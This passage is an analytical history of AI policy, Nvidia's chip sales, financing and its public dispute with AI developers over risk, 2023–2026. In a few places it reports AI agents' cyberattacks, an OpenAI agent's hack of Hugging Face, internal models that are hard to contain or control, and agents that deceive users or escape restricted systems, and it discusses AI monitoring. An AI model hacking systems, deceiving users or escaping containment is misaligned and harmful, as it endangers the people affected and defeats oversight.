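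The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction drives out other fears in an ordinary reader's mind. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because participants could give every danger a high score without having to choose among them. Legislators have limited hearings and staff, and foundations have limited budgets, so either may worry equally about two dangers and still fund only one. To test for distraction in institutions, researchers would have to follow budgets and legislative calendars. They would also have to consider what a funder would otherwise have supported. A donor who pays for research on controlling superintelligence might otherwise have given the money to malaria treatment, not to studies of biased software.

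Oldenburg and Papyshev argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that stories about AI can narrow the policies governments consider. They compare Andreessen's manifesto with one text from a group that fears extinction and one from a group that studies present injustice, and find that believers in extinction risk favour central control by experts. A comparison of three texts is evidence of how these camps argue, not of what governments did.

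The legislative record from 2023 and 2024 is mixed, but it suggests more often that concern about catastrophic risks added to work on present harms than that it displaced that work. The Bletchley summit supports the critics, since more than 100 campaigners and organisations complained that it neglected workers and communities already affected by AI and dwelt on remote dangers. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the European Union's AI Act as a law about present harms, and it does restrict AI in hiring, policing and credit. In 2023, while von der Leyen was quoting the extinction statement, the Act's negotiators kept those restrictions and added duties for developers of the most powerful models. In California, Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks in the same month that he signed 17 others on generative AI, including laws against sexual deepfakes and election deception.

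## Selling computing power to investors and governments, 2023–2026

The chatbot companies needed data centres, buildings full of servers where developers train and run their models. Nvidia sold most of the AI chips inside them, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rented out the computing power as a cloud service. By 2024 Nvidia was also trying to sell to governments, and it explained in simple terms what they would be buying.

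### "AI factories" and "sovereign AI"

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was calling data centres "AI factories" by 2022. He described them as taking in electricity and data and producing tokens for sale. The comparison presents computers as a source of income rather than a cost to cut, so a bigger data centre looks like a better investment. It also suits governments, which plan and subsidise factories. In January 2024 the European Commission gave the name "AI Factories" to a programme that opened public supercomputers to start-ups, and a year later it announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories". The comparison has limits, since faster chips make an AI factory's equipment outdated in a few years, while a power station can run for forty.

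The idea of "sovereign AI" gave each government a reason to want its own AI factory. In Dubai in February 2024, Huang said that every country needed to "own the production of their own intelligence", according to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO* on the company's blog. He advised leaders of developing countries to build infrastructure and train a language model on their own culture, which he said was "not that costly". BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024) reports that he also called fears about AI's dangers overblown and said that some interests were scaring people so that others would rely on them. This argument turned other vendors' warnings into a reason to buy from Nvidia. The company later removed the word "sovereign" from its blog post but kept using the term elsewhere.

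How much control a country gains depends on what it owns. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides sovereignty into data, compute, models and norms, and a new data centre adds mainly to compute. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, argue that companies selling sovereignty also get to define it. They compare the sales with the contracts that gave Western oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East, where states remained formally sovereign while foreigners controlled the oil. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies extracted a resource and AI vendors offer to supply one. Still, a government with a data centre full of American chips depends on American companies for replacements and software. If the government owns the data centre, it does decide who uses it, which is an advantage over renting.

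### Nvidia and the United Kingdom

On 9 June 2025 Huang shared a stage at London Tech Week with Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister. According to Tech.eu's *UK AI ecosystem “perfect for takeoff” but lacks infrastructure, says Nvidia CEO* (2025), he praised the country's universities and start-ups and called it the largest AI ecosystem in the world without its own infrastructure. Huang's remark supplied the first two steps of van Lente's promise–requirement cycle, the promise that Britain could lead and the requirement that it have the computing power to do so.

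The government's policy predated Huang's remark. In January it had set a goal of increasing public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and Sifted's *Nvidia's chief says UK is missing AI infrastructure* (2025) reported that Starmer announced £1 billion for compute on the day Huang spoke. Huang added urgency and an endorsement from a famous executive, which helped Starmer, who admitted he still had to convince a "sceptical" public.

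In the first agreement, according to UKTN's *What is in the UK-NVIDIA deal?* (2025), Nvidia offered researchers training and access to its tools for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and the government's science department would introduce Nvidia to universities. The agreement did not include chips. Nvidia also set up a UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum, whose members included BAE Systems, BT and National Grid, TechInformed reported.

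On 16 September, during President Trump's state visit, Nvidia (2025) announced that it and its partners would invest up to £11 billion in British AI factories. These would hold up to 120,000 Nvidia chips and be running by the end of 2026. Nscale, a young British cloud company, would install 60,000 of the chips, some in a supercomputer for Microsoft at Loughton in Essex and others in Stargate UK, a project with OpenAI.

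According to City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal*, Nvidia vice president David Hogan told reporters that the £11 billion covered land, power and operations as well as chip orders. Partners would therefore pay much of it, although many people read it as Nvidia's own money. Part of the partners' spending would also return to Nvidia as sales. Fortune (2025) put American companies' pledges that week at £31 billion, £22 billion of it from Microsoft. Google had pledged another £5 billion. With Nvidia's £11 billion, the three companies' pledges add up to £38 billion, so they were probably counting some of the same spending twice. Forecasters had inflated the nanotechnology market in a similar way.

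Some critics objected to the deal itself. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that courting American companies might weaken Britain's power to regulate them. A writer in The New World expected most of the money to return to the United States.

A year later, the two most prominent projects had stalled:

| Pledge of September 2025 | Position by October 2026 |
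|---|---|
| Loughton: more than 24,000 chips for Microsoft | Microsoft had withdrawn, and the site had no grid connection before the 2030s |
| Stargate UK: 8,000 chips at first, up to 31,000 later | OpenAI had paused it in April |
| CoreWeave, an American cloud company: most of the other 60,000 chips | Under construction in June, by Nvidia's account |

At full size, Loughton and Stargate UK would have held about 55,000 of Nscale's 60,000 chips. Electricity was the main obstacle at Loughton. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reported that power had been due at the site by the end of 2026. Nscale said it would look for other sources and remained committed to the project. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that the site needed 90 megawatts and that people were still using it to store scaffolding in March.

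OpenAI gave a different reason for pausing its Stargate UK data center. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quoted the company as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) took "regulation" to mean copyright rules. OpenAI was also cutting spending before going public, so the British conditions may not have been decisive. But its statement gave the government a reason to loosen its rules to get the project back.

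The queue to connect to the British grid had filled with similar promises. Ingham reports that contracted offers for new electricity demand tripled from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts. In July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which developers would lose if they left the queue early. The developer of a 90-megawatt site would risk losing between £21 million and £64 million, a kind of penalty that few of the promises in this history have carried.

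Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, published in June 2026, was more optimistic. It counted twice as many cloud companies planning to build in Britain as a year before, though these were plans rather than finished facilities. Its main working example was Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,400 Nvidia chips. The head of Cosine, a start-up using it to train a programming model, said that access to it "enables the project, full stop". Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, a month after Huang's remark, but the government had announced it in 2023 and promised the new AI Safety Institute priority access. The machine that did most for British safety research was therefore not a result of the September package, whose requirements covered chips, electricity and dates but not hazards.

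### The money by late 2026

In early 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) planned $175–185 billion, and Meta planned $115–135 billion. Most of this roughly $500 billion was for data centres and the equipment inside them.

Much of the money went to Nvidia, which reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier. Colette Kress presented the results as interim chief executive. According to *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, one of which raised national security concerns.

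Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported the company's forecast that revenue would rise 12 percent the next quarter, to about $130 billion. But the forecast quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. If sales are spread evenly across each quarter, weekly revenue would rise only about 4 percent, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Nvidia usually beats its own forecasts, so growth may not slow that much.

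Nvidia also risked its own money on its forecast. Its supply commitments, which are largely orders for parts and factory capacity, rose in one quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion. At its current profit margins, products made from parts costing $390 billion would sell for well over a trillion dollars. Chip factories and memory makers then expand to meet those orders, much as suppliers once prepared for the dates in the chip industry's roadmap.

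Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth per year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It is still far faster than Moore's two-year doubling, but the two aren't directly comparable because Epoch's figure includes growth in the number of chips sold as well as improvements in the chips.

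### When a supplier invests in its customers

Critics suspect that chip makers create some of this demand themselves, and they call the practice circular financing. Suppose a chip maker has forecast rising sales, and a young cloud company would like to buy its chips but has no money:

1. The chip maker buys $10 billion of the cloud company's shares.
2. Banks see a famous backer, and chips they could seize and resell, and lend another $20 billion.
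3. The cloud company spends $20 billion on chips and $10 billion on land, power and buildings.
4. The chip maker reports $20 billion of sales, as it had forecast.
5. Investors take the sales as proof of demand and pay more for shares in both companies, which makes the next round easier to finance.

The chip maker takes less risk than it seems to. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so $20 billion of chips would cost it about $5 billion to make. Including its shares in the cloud company, it has paid out $15 billion and received $20 billion. Even if the cloud company fails and the shares become worthless, the chip maker is $5 billion ahead before its other expenses, and the banks bear most of the loss.

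Several real deals resemble parts of this example. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The companies settled on $30 billion the following February. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia chips. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. AFP's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) describes Nscale as backed by Nvidia too.

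Critics often compare Nvidia to Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment that lent start-ups billions of dollars around 2000 to buy its products. When the start-ups failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the customers. Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to analysts in November 2025, saying it had invested $3.7 billion in other companies in the latest quarter, about 7 percent of its revenue. Its defenders add that it is normal for an investor to help a sound customer grow faster, and that the chips are in heavy use because people pay for what they produce.

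The 7 percent counts only Nvidia's own investments. As the example shows, each dollar Nvidia invests can bring in more from lenders, so the investments may support a larger share of sales. In Nvidia's latest figures, sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, a category that covers companies like Nscale, nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion and provided more than half of the company's growth. The category also includes many ordinary buyers, so its growth is a reason to ask for more detail but doesn't prove circularity.

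Critics look at where a customer's money came from, while defenders look at whether the customer's own users will pay. The second matters more in the long run, because a supplier can meet a forecast of chip sales by financing the buyers, but it cannot make millions of people keep paying for AI services they do not want. The spread of programming agents in 2026 supports the defenders. Nscale is harder to judge. Ingham reports that it lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, while holding contracts with Microsoft worth $44 billion until 2033. If Nscale can build what it has promised, those contracts would bring in about $6 billion a year, roughly twenty times its current rate of sales.

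This kind of financing probably also makes strict safety rules harder to pass. A rule that stopped developers from training larger models would leave expensive chips idle and loans unpaid, so lenders, shareholders and vendors would all have a reason to oppose it.

### From safety to security and opportunity

While vendors were selling computing power to governments, officials stopped talking about AI mainly as a danger. The Paris summit in February 2025, which followed those at Bletchley and Seoul, dropped "safety" from its name and became the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told attendees he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. About sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

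Vendors had some influence on the change in Paris. France wanted investment and a national champion, and President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private AI projects just before the summit. In 2023 his government had tried to weaken the European rules for the most powerful models, a change the French developer Mistral had lobbied for. But Vance was there because Trump had won the 2024 election. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI safety, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. A week later, the success of a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which rivalled American models, cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion and made competition with China a reason to move quickly.

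Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it then put off the bill. The government's desire for economic growth and good relations with Trump explains the renaming and the delay at least as well as vendors' lobbying does. Huang's London speech and the investment package came later, so they cannot have caused the renaming.

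The renaming reduced attention to some harms more than others. The institute still tested models for dangerous abilities, and in July 2025 it opened a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. It had therefore given up little work on AI safety, if the term covers only catastrophic misuse and loss of control. It dropped its work on bias first. Critics of the 2023 warnings had feared that talk of extinction would push this work aside, but officials gave national security as the reason for their new priorities.

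The American institute changed more in tone. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The election is the obvious cause of this change, because officials were undoing a policy of the previous administration that they had campaigned against.

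The US AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, included several things vendors wanted. OpenAI had asked the government in March for relief from state AI laws, and the plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. It also promised faster permits for data centres and help in exporting complete American systems, from chips to applications, which suited Nvidia and the cloud companies. Yet the plan also recommended that the government test the most advanced models for national security risks and fund research on understanding and controlling AI. It suggested chips that could report their location, which Nvidia did not want.

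### Export controls and chip tracking

Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a broader rule that would have limited how many chips most countries could buy. Nvidia called it misguided, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. Chip buyers and several allied governments had also objected, and the new administration wanted to spread American technology before Chinese companies could offer their own. That policy also served Nvidia's interest, because its sovereign AI sales depended on the countries the rule would have limited.

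Nvidia's influence is clearer with the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The administration blocked the H20 in April 2025. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Officials said the reversal was part of trade talks over Chinese rare earths, which manufacturers need, so the meeting was not the only possible cause. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a 25 percent share. China had by then discouraged its companies from buying American chips, and Nvidia's forecast of November 2026 assumes no revenue from Chinese sales of data-centre computing chips.

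Vendors disagreed about chip export controls. Anthropic, which buys chips, argued for stricter controls. Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers first, while Nvidia lobbied against it. The White House's AI adviser also opposed the measure, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025.

Chip tracking matters to safety because compute is one of the few parts of AI development that outsiders can count. A government that wanted to check whether somebody was training a dangerous model, or keeping to an agreed limit, would first need to know where the chips were. Location checks use the fact that signals take time to travel. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only this chip can answer, using a secret key inside it, and measures the time *t* until the reply. If signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no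 farther away than

*d* = *v* · *t* / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. Response times cannot show who is using the chip or for what.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton proposed the Chip Security Act, which would have required location checks on exported chips. Nvidia replied in August that hidden controls would give hackers a way in and that its chips should have no "kill switches". That is a fair objection to a remote off switch but a weaker one to a location check, which need not let anyone control the chip. Nvidia had another reason to resist. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned it to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, and a buyer who suspects surveillance may choose a Chinese chip. In December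 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. It would help an honest owner find stolen chips, but a smuggler could leave it off.

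## Nvidia and the AI developers dispute the danger, 2026

During 2026 Jensen Huang argued in public with some of Nvidia's largest customers about how dangerous their products were. He began in January on the podcast *No Priors*, where he complained that respected people had been spreading a "doomer" story about the end of the world. He said frightened people would not invest in making AI safer and more useful. If he was right, a warning could help cause the harm it described by reducing the money available to prevent it.

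Doomer stories did not keep investors away from AI as a whole in 2026. The largest cloud companies planned record spending, and by October Nvidia's quarterly sales had doubled. These totals don't show whether safety research lost funding.

### Export controls and a hacked platform

On 19 March a questioner at Nvidia's technology conference asked Huang how Anthropic could have better handled its contract negotiations with the Pentagon. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he answered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

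He gave no rule for telling the two apart, though one would be useful in cases like Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic withheld the model because it could find many critical flaws in software. The news scared people, but software makers could check the flaws for themselves. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a paper on how people talk about AI, treats the episode as a sudden jump in what AI could do in cyberattacks.

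In June the Trump administration, which had until then regulated AI lightly, put export controls on Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic closed all public access to them on 12 June. Trump also signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit new models for government screening before release. The most likely reason for these steps is what Anthropic had shown its models could do, so it is hard to tell how much officials were responding to the vendor's warning and how much to the evidence behind it.

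*Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026) reports a 16 June interview in which Huang accepted the need for some regulation and safety standards. He said national security should come first, but he wanted officials to be "very specific" about a risk before they controlled exports. Nvidia had resisted controls on its chips for years, so he had a stake in that principle. He also compared AI with cars, which people feared would kill children until societies built pavements and crossings and stopped children playing in the road. That comparison suits a technology that spreads slowly, because people had decades to adapt to cars and a fault in one car did not spread to others.

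An OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, frightened the public more than any other event that summer. An AI agent is a program that can write and run code and act on other computer systems. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) reports that Nvidia now owns the platform. By mid-October the dark side of AI had dominated public debate for months, according to the Austrian magazine trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung* (2026), which identified a series of cyberattacks by AI agents as the trigger. About 300 experts had signed an open letter asking for stricter, internationally coordinated regulation. Executives had been issuing warnings since 2023, but the public's attention lasted this long only after an actual incident.

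Huang did not change his view. In July he told Axios that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense", and that so was the claim that AI would destroy half of American jobs.

### Huang's September

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, abruptly resigned. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought the technology might wipe out humanity before the decade ended, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

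On Thursday 10 September, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that the talk of AI's danger, at least in cybersecurity, was marketing for companies' upcoming products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reported the remarks and noted that Huang sells more chips as AI grows and faces fewer restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist.

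Critics had raised the same suspicion against the chatbot companies in 2023, and now it came from those companies' main supplier. In January Huang had said that fear drove money away from AI, but now he said it brought customers in. Both can happen, since a bank that fears hackers may buy a security product while a pension fund that fears catastrophe sells its AI shares, but Huang never said which effect was larger. His explanation also fails for the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had no reason to want. By mid-October Nvidia had launched its own safeguards for AI agents, so by his reasoning it also had a motive to talk up the problem.

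On 17 September he attended King Charles's meeting on AI at Dumfries House in Scotland, along with representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Regulate the products*, reported his view that lawmakers should regulate products built with AI, not the underlying technology. Healthcare and transport already have their own rules, he said, and new laws should fill gaps as they appear. He blamed the recent security problems on products released too early. He compared them to an omelette, a car or an aircraft engine that is not ready, and called proper testing in a sealed laboratory "good old-fashioned engineering".

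Much of this is sensible, but a rule for products applies only once there is a product. It would not cover a model that its developer uses internally and never sells, or one that escapes during testing by copying itself onto other computers, which an aircraft engine cannot do.

The next day CBS News released part of an interview in which Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and said the industry should go as fast as it could, whatever anyone else did. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasted this with his position a few weeks earlier, when Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, to call fear of AI a hoax. Huang would not call it that, and he advised any developer that felt it was losing control to slow down or stop for a while.

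Taken literally, a probability of zero is a very strong claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

P(disaster | evidence) = P(evidence | disaster) × P(disaster) / P(evidence)

If someone starts with P(disaster) at zero, no hack or test result can raise it, but someone who starts at one in a million can still revise the estimate. Huang probably meant that the chance was too small to plan for, because five days later he was discussing what to do if it were not that small.

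On 23 September, on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called fears of existential threats a distraction. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about risks to humanity at the same time. Huang also said that if developers had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", but he did not believe developers who said this. He described them as "companies with agency" that could decline to launch an unsafe product. He said they already faced civil and perhaps criminal liability for any damage they caused, and he wanted the existing laws applied.

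Liability discourages carelessness, but the deterrent weakens as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can earn $15 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so its shareholders gain on average. The threat of prison may restrain executives where money does not, but the worst outcome Coxon had in mind would leave no court to punish them.

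### Proposals to slow down

A developer that holds back alone may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't, without making the world much safer, which is the main argument for slowing down together. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among the executives who proposed an industry-wide slowdown, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI. An emergency brake is easier for a company to ask for because, unlike a slowdown, it doesn't set the company back until someone uses it.

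OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, soon faced an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development. According to TechSpot, the plaintiffs called the plan self-serving and said it was meant to limit competition, while the companies presented it as a safety measure. Such agreements are suspect under competition law for good reason. If the leading firms in any other industry agreed to improve their products more slowly, customers would get worse products and the firms could spend less on research without losing their lead.

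Chinese developers were only months behind and had signed nothing, so each month of delay under this agreement would have reduced the companies' lead. The slowdown therefore looks less like a profitable cartel, unless governments forced everyone else to slow down too. A slowdown backed by law would be better protected against lawsuits, but it would also do more to shut out newcomers.

Whatever the developers' motives, a slowdown would cost Nvidia heavily. The company had made $390 billion in supply commitments on the assumption that customers would keep buying more chips, so Huang had a commercial reason to say that the danger was imaginary and that the developers were powerful enough to manage it alone.

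### The $250 million pledge

On 14 October, during a tour of Europe, Huang announced that Nvidia would give British researchers $250 million of compute over five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it would go to the wider research community, and the rest to Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London).

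The pledge was for compute worth $50 million a year, not cash. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia would deliver it through British partner cloud companies that use its chips, and that it had yet to choose the companies or agree the terms. How much compute the researchers get therefore depends on how it is priced. At an illustrative $2.50 per hour for one chip, $50 million would keep about 2,300 chips running all year, and at $5 it would keep half as many. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,400 chips.

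This is a small sum for Nvidia, which took in about $53 million an hour in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A year of the donation equals slightly less than an hour of those sales. Nvidia had promised $1 billion to American universities, quantum computing and government cloud providers five days earlier. The donation might also cost Nvidia well below $250 million. If it chose a partner like CoreWeave, whose unsold capacity it has already agreed to buy, some of the donated time would cost it little extra.

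The sum is large for its recipients. The UK AI Security Institute's fund for research on controlling AI opened in 2025 with £15 million and grew to about £27 million by early 2026, which is less than one year of Nvidia's pledge. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the pledge a vote of confidence in British research and said it would help people get the resources they needed, according to Webindia123's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, added that public money for such computing would be hard to find.

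The universities said less. Carrillo (2026) reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that a week later Imperial had still not named the projects or departments that would benefit. But the case for accepting is clear, because a researcher who wants to know how often an agent deceives its user or escapes a restricted computer system has to run it thousands of times on long tasks. Without compute, academics have to take the developers' word for the results. Even OpenAI's superalignment team had complained of "struggling for compute".

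Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the gift was good for Britain's position but worried about who would define safety. He told Koopman that researchers who work mainly with one vendor's tools "may produce benchmarks that reflect that stack". The planned research covers secure agents, the security of open models and ways to reduce threats. It uses two Nvidia products, OpenShell, which is a system for running agents, and a design called Sentry. If researchers measured how often agents break out of OpenShell, the score would depend on both the agent and OpenShell, so a developer who uses a different system would learn little from it. But if the score became a national standard, that developer would have a reason to switch to Nvidia's tools. Bandyopadhyay wanted the government to insist on open publication and to tie the work to its own testing programme,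 which would help with this problem.

Those conditions would not change which questions researchers ask. They can still study how governments could track chips, or whether developers should train smaller models, but Nvidia's gift makes other projects cheaper, as its grants for GPU programming did fifteen years earlier. The two laboratories' main work is also broader than safety. BOLD develops ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and work alongside people, and the University of Oxford presents it as a national programme to transform how AI is developed. SOFAIR explores new open-source designs and ways to make AI easier to build and use. Nvidia said that researchers would use the donated compute only for safety and security, but much of this research could count as work on either safety or usefulness, because better-behaved agents are also more useful. No law fixes the gift's size or purpose,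 whereas one did for the genome project's ethics budget.

Huang gave his reason for the pledge's approach in an interview with Bloomberg in London. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026) printed the argument, which runs as follows:

1. People can use AI to contain and monitor AI.
2. The industry should therefore develop monitoring and containment faster.
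3. The monitor is itself an AI.
4. "So we should accelerate AI technology."

Many safety researchers would accept the first two steps, and the donated compute could help with both. The last step doesn't follow. A monitor has to be good enough to catch the system it watches, so its success depends on how fast monitors improve compared with the systems they monitor. If both double in skill each year, the monitor gains no advantage. The argument supports spending a larger share of compute on monitoring, but Huang's conclusion would also sell more chips for other uses.

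In the same interview he made a promise that developers had more reason to notice. Asked whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, he answered, "It's a hypothetical, but yes." He said he would talk to the developer first, and that Nvidia had a limited ability to judge what customers did with a general-purpose technology.

Nvidia is one of the few companies that could enforce a slowdown on its own, but Huang's promise to stop supplying unsafe developers is weaker than it sounds. Cutting off supply would not affect chips that a developer already had, and Nvidia had argued against building "kill switches" into them. Many developers rent their compute, so the cloud companies would have to cut them off too. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI and agreed to invest in Anthropic, so cutting off either company would damage its own investments. Huang didn't say what evidence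 would persuade him that a developer was unsafe. In making the promise, he conceded that a supplier bears some responsibility for what its customers build, which he had not emphasised in September.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, mostly about lost jobs, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, all harms that voters can already see. Loss of control over AI, the subject of most of the executives' dispute, was not prominent in the campaigns.

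Vendors had funded both sides. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, raised more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

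Transformer also judged that AI had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. When one party wins by a wide margin, a campaign group can do well just by having backed more of that party's candidates. The election most clearly settled who will run the hearings. The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with subpoenas as well as hearings. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had already objected that Huang would not testify to a Senate committee but had time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's club.

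### Alarm about Anthropic and inside it

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.

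By 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Both camps could sign because a company that builds a technology it calls dangerous looks reckless to safety researchers and hypocritical to people who want faster development. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a statement about its conduct could cost it money. The 2023 statement did not pose that risk because it named no company.

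On the same day, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

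"Many" is imprecise, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, these employees had a financial reason to keep quiet, since alarm could delay releases and lower the value of their shares. Their account also bears on Huang's argument in September that laboratories should shut if they could not contain their experiments, which he had treated as something no serious company would admit. Two months later, staff at two laboratories described models that were hard to contain. They did not describe containment as impossible, so Huang's condition had not been met, but it was no longer purely hypothetical.

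### Classifying two statements

Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, designed the VET framework to help people judge claims about AI. The letters stand for valence (how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is), effectiveness (how capable they think it is) and trajectory (how fast they expect progress, adoption and effects to come). Four common stories about AI combine these differently. Hype and Doom both describe strong AI arriving soon, but Hype is positive about it and Doom is negative. Denial is also negative, but describes AI that works badly and will improve slowly. Normalcy is neutral or mildly positive and describes moderate abilities and slow change.

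Coxon's resignation message and Huang's interview with CBS, made within about ten days of each other, can be sorted like this:

| | Coxon, September 2026 | Huang, 18 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Strongly negative: AI could kill everyone | Strongly positive: the industry should go as fast as it can |
| Effectiveness | Very strong | Strong: he had also declared that AGI had arrived |
| Trajectory | Fast: perhaps by the end of the decade | Fast, with no chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
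| Morris's category | Doom | Hype |

The two men differ mainly over whether AI's effects will be good or bad. Both expect very capable AI very soon. Morris observes that Doom, like Hype, can lead people to trust AI too much, because both present it as extremely effective. She thinks Hype discourages people from demanding protection against harm, while Doom makes the public overestimate the likelihood of very unlikely events and in extreme cases may inspire violence. She cites a man who attacked Sam Altman's home early in 2026 and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters.

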